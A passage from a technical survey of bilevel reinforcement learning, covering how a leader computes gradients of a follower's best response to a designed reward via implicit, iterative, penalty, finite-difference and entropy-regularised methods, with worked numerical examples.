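A follower with one decision and two actions is enough to test the formula. Suppose the first action earns 1, the second earns 0, and the follower picks the first with probability p. Its expected reward is p, whose second derivative in the logit is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = 0.5. At that point, the second derivative of log π is −0.25 for both actions. Only the first action earns a reward, so the printed formula gives 0.5 · 1 · (−0.25) = −0.125. Adding the outer-product term, 0.5 · 1 · 0.5² = 0.125, gives the correct value of zero.

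| Rewards | Chance of first action | Printed formula | Outer product | True Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | −0.047 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| 0 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 101 and 100 | 0.5 | −25.125 | 25.125 | 0 |

The problem is worst in the last two rows. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't affect the follower's choice, but it changes the printed Hessian and can reverse its sign. A leader using this formula would reach different conclusions depending on where it set the zero of the reward scale.

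The error can also reverse the leader's decision. In the bonus example at x = 1 and λ = 0.5, the true hypergradient is +0.5. With the entropy bonus counted as part of the reward, the printed formula gives a response of 2.9 instead of the correct 2. If both rewards are lower by 1, it gives −1.5. The hypergradient then becomes −1.3, so the leader lowers a bonus it should raise.

The appendix of the April 2024 version repeats the shorter formula in the bound on the Hessian's size, the bound on how quickly the Hessian changes, and the argument that its eigenvalues are not zero. Larger constants would repair the two bounds, since Chakraborty and colleagues already assume bounded scores, but the eigenvalue argument depends on the formula itself.

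This kind of mistake is easy to make with automatic differentiation. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, warned that differentiating a first-order estimator again "leads to missing terms", and gave a well-known meta-learning method as an example. Software usually computes a policy gradient by differentiating a surrogate loss, an artificial objective whose first derivative is correct. The surrogate treats the sampled rewards as constants, so its higher-order derivatives can be wrong. Foerster and colleagues instead multiply each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but whose derivative is the score, which gives an objective with correct derivatives of every order. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) noted that the original version could not use baselines, quantities subtracted from the reward to reduce noise, for higher-order derivatives.

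Foerster and colleagues singled out entropy bonuses as a practical danger, because the bonus depends directly on the policy parameters. For a follower with a single decision, let G = r_x − λ log π be the reward plus the sampled entropy bonus, and let S be the score of the chosen action. The correct Hessian is:

J_θθ = E[ G (S Sᵀ + ∇_θ S) ] − λ E[ S Sᵀ ]

At the follower's optimum, G is the same for every action, so the first expectation is zero and the second part is the entire Hessian. In the bonus example, it equals −λp(1 − p). Repeated use of the surrogate loss drops this part, so the computed Hessian is zero and the leader has to divide by it.

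### What A-PARL assumes about the follower

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the follower's optimum is unique and that the Hessian's eigenvalues, positive or negative, stay at least a fixed distance from zero. They also assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared length of the follower's gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of its shortfall from the maximum value, so gradient ascent cannot stall far from the optimum. They argue that softmax policies meet the PL and eigenvalue conditions, but the bonus example violates all three assumptions when its entropy bonus is removed.

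Without entropy, the follower's gradient is p(1 − p)(x − c). If the bonus x exceeds the cost of effort c, this gradient is positive at every finite logit. The follower always gains by working more often, so training keeps raising the logit and no finite θ*(x) exists to differentiate. The same happens in any finite MDP where a single deterministic policy is best, because a softmax policy cannot reach a probability of 1 with finite logits.

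The other two assumptions fail as the logit grows. The Hessian is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)(x − c), which tends to zero as p approaches 1. The squared gradient divided by the shortfall is p²(1 − p)(x − c), which also tends to zero, so no positive constant satisfies the PL condition.

A-PARL would still return a number, since it stops after K steps. At x = 2 and c = 1, the formula predicts that the chance of working rises at a rate of 0.11 per unit of bonus if training stops at p = 0.9, and 0.001 if it stops at p = 0.999. The true best response does not change there, so the predicted increases result from unfinished training.

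An entropy bonus gives the follower a finite optimum, but the Hessian of J is still singular for a softmax policy with one logit per action. Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so J is flat in that direction. With two actions, the Hessian at the optimum is λp(1 − p) times a matrix with −1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that zero eigenvalues cannot occur if the features used to compute the logits are independent. But the features are independent when every action has its own logit, so the argument fails even if their Hessian formula is correct. Fixing one logit in each state at zero removes the redundancy, and the Hessian at the optimum is then invertible if there is an entropy bonus and the policy visits every state.

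Bounded rewards also prevent the PL condition from holding for all policy parameters when these can be arbitrarily large, as logits can. The condition implies that the follower's shortfall grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from the optimum, a fact Chakraborty and colleagues use in their proof. But if no reward exceeds R in size, the shortfall over T steps is at most 2RT. The condition can therefore hold only within some distance of the optimum, and the proof would need to show that training stays there.

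The experiments in *PARL* do not settle these questions, because they did not use the algorithm as written. The listed settings are for soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus that the follower in the theory does not have. For some of the simulated robots, the networks had 1,024 units in each hidden layer. There are about a million weights between two such layers, and the Hessian for those weights alone would have about a trillion entries. Chakraborty and colleagues report using software libraries for differentiating through learning, along with first-order approximations. Their results are evidence for including the follower's response in the leader's objective, but not for computing it with an explicit inverse Hessian. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, conclude that the Hessian makes the method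 hard to scale to policies with many parameters.

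## Cheaper substitutes for the inverse Hessian

A policy with 10,000 parameters is small by current standards, but its Hessian has 100 million entries and takes up 400 megabytes in single precision. Solving a linear system with that matrix directly takes on the order of a trillion operations, and the leader has to solve a new system after every change in the reward. Storage grows with the square of the number of parameters and computation with the cube, so at a million parameters the Hessian takes up four terabytes and one solve takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

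If the follower has an entropy bonus, the leader can sometimes do without the Hessian. Yang and colleagues derive the hypergradient for this case from first-order information alone. Other methods approximate the effect of the inverse Hessian or replace it with a comparison between policies.

### Solving for one vector

The response term is −J_θxᵀ J_θθ⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ. Since ∂f/∂θ is a vector, the leader never needs the inverse itself, only its product with that vector. Write g for ∂f/∂θ and A for the negative Hessian −J_θθ, whose eigenvalues are positive at a well-behaved maximum. The leader then takes two steps:

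1. Solve A v = g for the vector v.
2. Compute J_θxᵀ v, which is the response term.

This is the adjoint method, which solves one linear system regardless of the number of reward parameters. Computing the response Jacobian first would require solving one system per parameter.

The leader can carry out both steps without writing down either matrix. For any fixed vector u, the product uᵀJ_θ is a scalar, and its gradient in θ is the Hessian times u. Automatic differentiation computes this Hessian-vector product with a small multiple of the computation needed for the follower's gradient. The gradient of vᵀJ_θ in x gives J_θxᵀ v in the same way. The objective being differentiated must still have correct second derivatives, so the problem with surrogate losses applies here too.

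The technician with two jobs is a convenient test case. Suppose both bonuses are 2, and a unit of effort is worth 10 to the employer on the first job and 6 on the second. After paying the bonuses, the employer gains 8 and 4 from an extra unit of effort, so g = (8, 4). The matrix A has 10 on its diagonal and 6 elsewhere, and the cross-derivative is the identity, so the response term is v itself. Solving Av = g exactly gives v = (0.875, −0.125). The technician puts 0.125 units of effort into each job, so the direct term is −0.125 for each bonus and the hypergradient is (0.75, −0.25). The employer therefore gains by raising the first bonus and cutting the second. Cutting the second bonus helps even though the second job is profitable, because effort on it makes the more valuable first job more tiring.

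### Conjugate gradients, Neumann series and the identity

The conjugate gradient method solves A v = g iteratively, using one Hessian-vector product per step. Solving this system is equivalent to maximising gᵀv − ½vᵀA v. Plain gradient ascent on this function tends to zigzag, partly undoing earlier progress. Conjugate gradients avoid this by choosing directions p₁, p₂, … with p_iᵀA p_j = 0 whenever i ≠ j, so that a step along one direction keeps v optimal along the earlier ones. Without rounding errors, the method finishes in at most d steps, where d is the number of policy parameters. It often gets close much sooner if the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of A to the smallest, is moderate.

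The method requires the matrix A to be symmetric, to have positive eigenvalues, and to stay the same at every step. If the follower's training stops early, A can have negative eigenvalues, and a step may go in the wrong direction. If the leader estimates each product with A from a new batch of trajectories, the search directions are no longer conjugate.

A truncated Neumann series is slower but simpler. It extends the geometric series for 1/a to matrices:

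A⁻¹ = η [ I + (I − ηA) + (I − ηA)² + … ]

The leader multiplies g by the series and stops after k terms, computing each term from the previous one with one Hessian-vector product. The series converges if all eigenvalues of A are positive and η is less than 2 divided by the largest. In a direction with eigenvalue μ, the first k terms recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ημ)^k of the true solution, so convergence is slowest where the follower's objective is flattest. If the condition number is 10,000 and η is 1 over the largest eigenvalue, reducing the error in the flattest direction to 1% takes about 46,000 terms. The standard bound for conjugate gradients guarantees comparable accuracy in fewer than 300 steps.

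The series handles noise better, however. In the earlier example, where the true Hessian is −0.125 and the cross-derivative is 0.25, inverting noisy estimates of the Hessian gave an average response of 3.1 instead of 2. Five terms of the series with η = 4 give 1.94 on average if each multiplication uses its own independent estimate of the Hessian. The remaining error comes only from truncation, because the expected product of independent estimates is the product of their expectations.

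The identity approximation keeps only the first term and replaces A⁻¹ with the number η. It needs no second derivatives in θ, but it is accurate only if every eigenvalue that matters is close to 1/η, which depends on how the policy is parameterized. In the bonus example with log-odds as the parameter, x = 2, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the approximation with η = 1 gives a response of 0.000045, but the true response is 10.

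For the two-job technician, the eigenvalues of A are 16 and 4. With η = 1/16, the approximations give these response terms:

| Approximation | Hessian-vector products | First bonus | Second bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Neumann series, 3 terms | 2 | 0.664 | 0.086 |
| Neumann series, 10 terms | 9 | 0.847 | −0.097 |
| Conjugate gradients, 1 step | 1 | 0.541 | 0.270 |
| Conjugate gradients, 2 steps (exact) | 2 | 0.875 | −0.125 |

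After adding the direct term of −0.125, an employer using the identity approximation would raise the second bonus instead of cutting it. One step of conjugate gradients leads to the same mistake. Three terms of the Neumann series are enough to get the gradient's sign right, but its magnitude is still far off.

Both iterative solvers work despite the redundant logits that make a softmax policy's Hessian singular. The redundant direction does not affect either player's payoff, so neither g nor any product with A has a component along it. A solver that starts from zero therefore never moves along it.

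A binding constraint is a more serious obstacle. The implicit formula requires J_θ to be zero, but a follower with a cap on its fuel use may stop at the cap while J_θ is still nonzero. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) points out that most analyses of bilevel reinforcement learning assume an unconstrained follower.

### Weighting a designer's hints

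Designers often add hints to a reward that is hard to learn from. An agent that earns a reward only at a distant goal gets no feedback until it arrives, so the designer adds a bonus for progress. With a badly chosen bonus, the agent may collect the bonus forever and ignore the goal. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use implicit gradients to learn how much weight such hints should get. In most of their experiments, the follower's reward is:

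r_x(s, a) = x₁(s) + x₂(s) r_p(s, a) + x₃(s) r_aux(s, a)

Here r_p is the primary reward, which measures what the designer wants, and r_aux is the hint. The weights x₁, x₂ and x₃ vary with the state. The leader maximises the follower's return under r_p alone, minus a penalty on the follower's discount factor, which the leader can also adjust. The penalty favours rewards that guide the follower without requiring it to look far ahead. The reward weights affect the leader's objective only through the policy, so the gradient with respect to them has no direct term, only the response term.

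The algorithm, BARFI, first trains the follower on the sum of r_p and r_aux, without weights. With the listed settings, it then runs three new episodes, updates the reward weights and gives the follower 15 policy updates, starting from its previous policy. The leader approximates the inverse Hessian with a six-term Neumann series, so time and memory grow linearly with the number of parameters. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that 15 updates may leave the follower short of its optimum, but argue that small reward changes should move the optimum only slightly.

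The follower learns from stored episodes, and BARFI's Hessian treats these episodes as fixed data. Omitting the outer product of scores is therefore consistent with the follower's update rule, although the same omission was an error in *PARL*. However, the derivative ignores how a new reward would change the episodes the follower collects later.

The method's printed pseudocode has two sign errors. It applies the series to the Hessian of an objective that the follower maximises. That Hessian's eigenvalues are negative at a maximum, so the terms grow instead of shrinking. The pseudocode also drops the minus sign in front of the inverse. As a result, the first term still has the right sign and a short series behaves much like the identity approximation, but adding terms would make the approximation worse. Applying the series to the negative Hessian fixes both errors.

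The main experiments used CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, and MountainCar, where it earns a reward of 1 for getting a car up a hill. In CartPole, the hint rewarded actions that matched either a good controller or a bad one. In MountainCar, it rewarded either a known good strategy or high speed, which is only partly useful.

| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
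|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain sum of rewards | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI lost a little performance with the good CartPole hint but avoided a collapse with the bad one. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state, which provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This guarantee did not apply to the CartPole hints because they depended on the action. A constant bonus for good actions becomes a small penalty when γ is below 1, which explains why shaping failed with the good hint and succeeded with the bad one.

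On a grid where reaching the goal gave a reward of 100 and each visit to the centre gave 50, a follower trained on the plain sum of these rewards circled the centre. BARFI learned to penalise those visits. Gupta and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When they quadrupled the penalty for effort, only BARFI and an unrolled variant of it still made progress. The robot's policy network had a single hidden layer of 32 units and fewer than a thousand weights. A computer could easily have stored its full Hessian, so the experiment does not show that the series works for large networks.

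### Unrolling the follower's training

An alternative to differentiating the condition for an optimum is to differentiate the training that leads there. If the follower takes gradient steps of size α, then θ_{k+1} = θ_k + α J_θ(x, θ_k). Let D_k be the derivative of θ_k in x. Differentiating the update gives:

D_{k+1} = (I − αA) D_k + α J_θx, starting from D₀ = 0

Both A and J_θx are evaluated at θ_k. After K steps, the leader has the derivative of the policy the follower has actually reached.

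Automatic differentiation usually works backwards through the steps, so it must store every intermediate policy and the data behind each update. For 1,000 updates of a 10,000-parameter policy, the policies alone take up ten million numbers. Carrying D_k forward avoids storing this history, but D_k has one entry for every pair of policy and reward parameters. Gupta and colleagues found that their unrolled variant needed more memory and computing time as the number of updates grew, and they do not recommend it.

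Unrolling fewer steps saves memory, but the gradient then misses more of the reward's long-term effect. If A and J_θx barely change during training, unrolling K steps gives the first K terms of the Neumann series, with α in place of η. One unrolled step is then the identity approximation, and in the two-job example it again gives the second bonus the wrong sign. If αμ is 0.001 in some direction, one step captures 0.1% of the eventual response, 100 steps capture 10% and 1,000 steps capture 63%. With few steps, a reward whose benefits appear only after much further training therefore gets almost no credit.

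*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses one-step unrolling to learn an intrinsic reward, which the agent receives in addition to its task reward. The agent updates its policy using both rewards. The method then improves the intrinsic reward by differentiating the updated policy's task return through that update. Each improvement needs only the latest update, so the agent can learn its policy and its reward at the same time. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) notes that this method, unlike Sorg and colleagues' method, suits agents that learn without a model of their environment.

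If the actual follower stops after K updates, the unrolled gradient is the right one, because the implicit formula describes an optimum the follower never reaches. But the unrolled gradient depends on training details such as the step size. If the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, both the training and its derivative diverge.

### Charging for distance from the optimum

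Penalty methods let the leader search over x and θ together and charge it whenever θ is not optimal for the follower:

maximise f(x, θ) − w p(x, θ) over x and θ

The penalty p is zero when θ is a best response and positive otherwise, and w is its weight. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, propose two penalties. The value penalty is the reward the follower gives up by using θ:

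p(x, θ) = max_θ′ J(x, θ′) − J(x, θ)

The penalty's gradient in x does not require the response Jacobian, even though the maximising policy θ*(x) changes with x. J is flat in θ at its maximum, so a small change in that policy has no first-order effect on the maximum value. The gradient is therefore J_x(x, θ*(x)) − J_x(x, θ). Each J_x is the expected discounted sum of ∇_x r_x along a trajectory, so the leader can estimate both terms by running the two policies and averaging these sums. The penalty's gradient in θ is an ordinary policy gradient.

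The Bellman penalty requires a regularised follower. In each state, it compares the policy's choice of action with the best one, assuming the follower acts optimally afterwards. With an entropy bonus, it equals λ times the KL divergence from the policy to the best response, averaged over a fixed distribution that includes every state. To estimate its gradient in x, the leader runs trajectories whose first action comes from θ and whose later actions come from the best response. If the follower makes only one decision, the two penalties are the same.

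Their algorithm repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward until the policy is nearly optimal, uses it to estimate the gradient of the penalty, and takes one gradient step in x and θ. It outputs a reward and a policy that is nearly optimal for that reward.

The weight w determines how far the leader's plan can stray from what the follower would really do. In the original technician example, where the technician maximises xθ − 5θ² and the employer earns (8 − x)θ, the value penalty is 5(θ − x/10)². Maximising the penalised objective gives:

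| Weight w | Bonus | Planned share of careful work | Actual share | Planned payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 6.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.79 | 42.1% | 37.9% | 1.77 | 1.596 |
| 100 | 3.98 | 40.2% | 39.8% | 1.62 | 1.600 |

With a weight of 1, the employer pays nothing and assumes the technician will work carefully anyway. A weight of 10 already gives a good bonus, although the planned payoff is still too high. The leader should therefore judge a reward by training a follower on it, rather than by the policy that the penalised problem returns.

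A large weight slows gradient-based optimisation. At w = 100, the penalised objective curves about 5,000 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest, so steps small enough for the steep direction make slow progress along the flat one. Shen and colleagues prove convergence with a step size that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/w. Under their bounds, cutting the permitted distance from optimality a hundredfold requires a weight a hundred times as large with the value penalty but only ten times as large with the Bellman penalty. The two distances are in different units, so this does not make the Bellman penalty ten times better.

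The implicit function theorem does not require concavity, so Shen and colleagues overstate the problem when they also argue that implicit gradients are not well defined in reinforcement learning because the follower's objective is not concave. Non-concavity does undermine many convergence proofs for implicit methods, a problem that the proofs for penalty methods avoid when the state and action spaces are finite.

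The first experiments used ten random games with 100 states and five actions for each player. The penalty methods earned the leader more than a baseline in which each player followed its own gradient, and the value penalty did best. Shen and colleagues then learned rewards for three Atari games from between 2,100 and 9,000 comparisons of short clips, which they labelled automatically using the game's true score. They compared the penalty method with a standard preference-learning method that ignores the response term. In Seaquest, both methods ended with similar scores, but the standard method was less stable. In BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, the penalty method scored higher and came close to an agent trained on the true score.

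The method also extends to two followers playing a zero-sum game. In that case, the follower's shortfall is replaced by the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own policy. In five random environments, the incentives it found gave the designer a higher payoff than those found by an earlier gradient method.

### Comparing two nearby followers

If the leader solves for the best θ at every x, the penalty method becomes a formula for the hypergradient. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, train two followers on the current reward. One maximises J and reaches θ*. The other maximises J + σf, which gives the leader's objective a small weight σ = 1/w, and reaches θ_σ. The estimate of the hypergradient is:

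∂f/∂x + [ J_x(x, θ_σ) − J_x(x, θ*) ] / σ, with ∂f/∂x taken at θ_σ

The inverse Hessian enters through the second follower's optimality condition, J_θ + σ ∂f/∂θ = 0. For small σ, this condition gives θ_σ ≈ θ* + σA⁻¹g = θ* + σv. Training the second follower therefore solves the adjoint system without second derivatives. The shift σv changes J_x by about σJ_θxᵀ v, and dividing this change by σ gives the response term.

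At a bonus of 2, the technician's best response is 0.2. With σ = 0.1, the second follower chooses 0.26. J_x is θ in this example, so the response term is (0.26 − 0.2)/0.1 = 0.6, which is exact. The direct term is −0.26 instead of −0.2, so the total is 0.34 instead of 0.4. With σ = 0.01, the total is 0.394. The pseudocode in the 2025 paper gives the difference the opposite sign from the paper's gradient formula, so an employer who followed the pseudocode with σ = 0.1 would compute −0.86 and cut the bonus.

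A smaller σ reduces this bias but magnifies noise. Suppose the employer estimates each follower's share of careful work from 10,000 separate services. The standard error of the estimated response is 0.06 at σ = 0.1 but 0.57 at σ = 0.01, almost as large as the response itself. Saxena and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which the squared bias grows with σ² while the sampling error grows with 1/σ². A smaller σ also magnifies the error from incomplete training. If the second follower stops 0.005 short of its optimum, the estimated response is off by 0.05 at σ = 0.1 and by 0.5 at σ = 0.01.

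In their 2026 paper, Gaur and colleagues reduced the sampling noise by evaluating both policies on the same trajectories, with weights that correct for the difference between the policies. In the technician example, the employer could observe 10,000 services by the first follower and reweight them to represent the second. The random errors then largely cancel, and the standard error is 0.012 at either value of σ. They also trained the two followers' value estimates as a pair, because errors in separately trained estimates would also grow when divided by σ. On a simulated walking task with rewards learned from preferences, their method had higher average returns over five runs than an adapted version of the 2025 method. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this result does not isolate the benefit of shared trajectories.

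When the follower's options are nearly tied, the estimate depends heavily on σ. In the bonus example without entropy, with x = 0.9, c = 1 and b = 3, the follower rests and the true derivative is zero. With σ = 0.1, the second follower works, because a tenth of the leader's gain of 2.1 exceeds the follower's loss of 0.1, and the estimated hypergradient is 9. With σ = 0.01, the second follower rests and the estimate is zero. The estimate from the larger σ is a poor derivative, but it usefully suggests that a slightly higher bonus would benefit the leader.

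The 2025 proof rules out such cases by assuming that the second follower's objective satisfies the PL condition at every small σ. In practice, the leader must also be able to retrain the follower on an altered objective, which is feasible with a simulated agent but not with a human technician.

### Perturbing the reward and training again

Zeroth-order methods need only the leader's score. The leader changes x slightly, lets the follower adapt, and compares the results. For one reward parameter, the central difference is:

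[ F(x + ε) − F(x − ε) ] / 2ε

In the technician example at x = 2 with ε = 0.1, the two payoffs are 1.239 and 1.159, which gives the correct slope of 0.4. The estimate includes the direct term and every effect of how the follower learns, and the leader doesn't need to see the follower's policy or reward function. A wide enough perturbation also detects jumps. With the unregularised follower at x = 0.9, ε = 0.2 gives a slope of 4.75, while ε = 0.05 gives zero.

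Small perturbations amplify noise, as with two nearby followers. If each payoff in the technician example has a random error of 0.05 from training and evaluation, the slope of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.35. The leader can use a larger ε, average over repeated runs, or give both followers the same random seeds so that some of the errors cancel.

With n reward parameters, changing them one at a time takes 2n trained followers for each gradient. The leader can instead change all of them at once along a random direction u, with independent standard normal entries, and use:

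u · [ F(x + εu) − F(x − εu) ] / 2ε

Evolution strategies build on this idea by using a population of random perturbations. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) used them to tune intrinsic rewards based on game points.

Each random direction requires two trained followers, however large n is, but gives little information about the other n − 1 directions. For a smooth objective and small ε, averaging over m directions leaves a squared error of about (n + 1)/m times the squared length of the true gradient. With ten reward parameters, reducing the typical error to half the gradient's length takes 44 directions, or 88 trained followers. With a thousand parameters, the same accuracy takes about 4,000 directions, or 8,000 trained followers, for each step in x.

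## The exact derivative when the follower is entropy-regularised

The methods so far treat the follower's training as a general optimisation problem. When the follower is entropy-regularised, its optimal policy is a softmax of its soft Q-values, which satisfy the soft Bellman equations. Differentiating these equations gives the exact derivative of the policy with respect to the reward. This requires solving one linear system with one row per state, and no second derivatives.

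*Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) derives the gradient this way for a designer who can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues later built an algorithm on the same idea for a designer who can change only the rewards. Neu and Szepesvári, Sorg and colleagues, and Li and Burdick had already used recursions for the derivative of Q-values. Li and Burdick's *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) uses gradients of Q-values to update an estimate of an agent's reward as new actions are observed.

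### Deriving the closed form

The soft value V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ) is also the normalising constant of the softmax, so the follower's optimal policy is:

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

Write ∇ for the derivative in x. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the softmax derivative:

∇π(a | s) = (π(a | s) / λ) · [ ∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s) ]

The bracket is the derivative of the action's advantage. If a reward change raises every Q-value in a state by the same amount, the follower's behaviour in that state stays the same.

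The two derivatives in the bracket come from the soft Bellman equations. When x affects only the rewards, differentiating those equations gives:

∇Q(s, a) = ∇r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′)

∇V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)

Let P^π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the follower's policy, and let m(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) ∇r(s, a) be the average reward derivative in state s. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a linear system:

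(I − γP^π) ∇V = m

The matrix I − γP^π always has an inverse. Suppose (I − γP^π)v = 0 for some vector v, so that v = γP^π v. Each entry of P^π v is a weighted average of the entries of v, so the largest absolute value among the entries of v is at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, v must be zero.

Yang and colleagues reach the same system through the contraction mentioned earlier. The soft Bellman equations map a guess for V to a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, the new ones differ by at most γδ, because a smoothed maximum never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs. The true V is the map's only fixed point, and the map's derivative there is γP^π. The implicit function theorem applies as it did to the follower's gradient, but the matrix to invert is now I − γP^π. Its eigenvalues all have absolute values between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, so it is invertible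 without any assumption that the follower's objective is concave or has an invertible Hessian.

The inverse is the sum I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, in which the power t gives the follower's location after t steps. The solution is therefore:

∇V(s) = E[ ∇r(s₀, a₀) + γ ∇r(s₁, a₁) + γ² ∇r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The derivative of the follower's value is the expected discounted sum of the reward derivatives along the follower's path. It is an ordinary value function with ∇r in place of the reward and no entropy bonus, so any method for evaluating a policy can compute it. Fixing the first action as well as the starting state gives ∇Q(s, a).

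In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Ma, Han and colleagues consider a leader who can set a separate payment for each state and action. The derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to one payment is then the expected discounted number of times the follower will collect it after taking action a in state s. A payment the follower rarely collects therefore hardly affects its choices.

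### A two-state example

Suppose a follower in state A can stay there or move to state B. Neither action gives a reward. State B gives a reward of x at every step, and the follower can never leave B. Let γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and x = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

State B offers no choice and so no entropy bonus, which makes its value x/(1 − γ) = 10x = 6.93. From A, going has a Q-value of 0.9 · 6.93 = 6.24, and staying has a Q-value of 0.9 V_A. The value of A must satisfy:

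V_A = log( exp(0.9 V_A) + exp(6.24) )

The solution is V_A = 6.93, the same as V_B. Both Q-values are then 6.24, and the follower goes with probability p = 0.5. The two states are equally valuable because an even choice between two actions has an entropy of ln 2, so the entropy bonus for a step in A equals the reward for a step in B.

Now differentiate in x. V_B = 10x has a slope of 10, so the Q-value of going has a slope of 9. The slope of V_A is the average of the two Q-slopes:

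dV_A/dx = 0.5 · 9 + 0.5 · 0.9 · dV_A/dx, so dV_A/dx = 4.5/0.55 = 8.18

| Quantity | Value at x = ln 2 | Derivative in x |
|---|---|---|
| Value of B | 6.93 | 10 |
| Q-value of going | 6.24 | 9 |
| Q-value of staying | 6.24 | 7.36 |
| Value of A | 6.93 | 8.18 |
| Probability of going | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The last row is the softmax derivative, 0.5 · (9 − 8.18) = 0.41. Changing x changes what the follower does in A, even though no reward in A depends on x. Solving the example again at x = ln 2 + 0.01 gives a probability of 0.5041, which matches the derivative.

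The figure of 8.18 is also the expected discounted number of steps the follower spends in B. The discounted steps across the two states total 10, so the other 1.82 are in A.

The value of going now rises by 9 per unit of x, and the value of staying rises by 7.36, because a follower who stays can still go tomorrow. Only the difference of 1.64 affects the choice. Multiplying it by the bonus example's slope, p(1 − p)/λ = 0.25, gives a response of 0.41. Ignoring the gain from staying would overestimate the response as 0.25 · 9 = 2.25.

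### The envelope theorem

The equation for ∇V contains no derivative of the policy, although the policy changes with x. By the envelope theorem, when a parameter changes slightly, the best achievable value changes, to first order, as if the optimiser had kept its old choice. The theorem applies here because V(s) is the maximum over policies of Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) plus the entropy bonus, so small changes to the optimal policy have no first-order effect on this sum. The gradient of the value penalty was easy to compute for the same reason.

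In the two-state example, raising x by 0.01 while holding p at 0.5 would increase the follower's value by 0.08182. If the follower adjusts p to 0.5041, its value increases by 0.08188, only 0.00006 more.

The leader's objective is generally not flat at that point. Suppose the leader gains 10 for every step the follower spends in B and pays the follower x of that. The same adjustment adds about 0.012 discounted steps in B, worth 0.12 to the leader before pay. At x = ln 2, the direct term is −8.18 and the response term is 11.33. The hypergradient is therefore 3.15, so the leader should raise the pay.

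The response term still vanishes if the leader and the follower have exactly the same objective, including the entropy bonus. Suppose instead that the leader wants to maximise the follower's reward but doesn't care about entropy. The direct term is 8.18. The response term is 0.84, because the follower's shift towards B raises its reward. The shift also lowers the follower's entropy bonus by 0.84, so the two effects cancel in the follower's own value.

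### When the leader also changes the transitions

A leader may control more than pay. A warehouse designer, for instance, can change where a robot's actions take it. The derivative of the Q-function then gains a term:

∇Q(s, a) = ∇r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′) + γ Σ_s′ ∇P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The new term is positive when x makes valuable next states more likely. The matrix I − γP^π stays the same, and only the right-hand side of the linear system changes. Chen et al. and Kudo et al. write the term as an expectation of V(s′) ∇log P(s′ | s, a), a form suited to estimation from samples. The direct term also changes, because x now alters the leader's trajectories even if the follower's policy stays fixed.

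This term requires more information about the follower. With fixed transitions, the leader needs the follower's policy and the reward derivatives, but not the rewards themselves. If x changes the transitions, the leader needs the follower's actual values. Kusaka and colleagues point out that behaviour alone does not determine these values. Potential-based shaping leaves the follower's policy unchanged but shifts its value in each state by an arbitrary amount, which biases the hypergradient. Adding the same constant to every value does not bias it, because the changes in the transition probabilities sum to zero.

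In the two-state example, suppose an attempt to go succeeds with probability q, which is currently 1, and otherwise leaves the follower in A. The follower values A and B equally, so the extra term γ(V_B − V_A) is zero and a slightly lower q would not affect its choice. Now take a second follower who loses 0.1 by staying and 1 by going, but earns the same pay in B. Its rewards are a shaped version of the first follower's, so the two behave identically at every x as long as q = 1. But the second follower's value in A is 5.93, so its probability of going changes at a rate of 0.041 per unit of q. A leader who had watched both followers respond to pay could not tell which one would respond to a lower q.

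### Why the Hessian is unnecessary

The closed form agrees with the implicit formula −J_θθ⁻¹ J_θx, because entropy gives the follower's Hessian a simple structure. Take a softmax policy with one logit per state and action, and let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s. The follower's gradient for a logit is:

d(s) π(a | s) · [ Q^π(s, a) − λ log π(a | s) − V^π(s) ]

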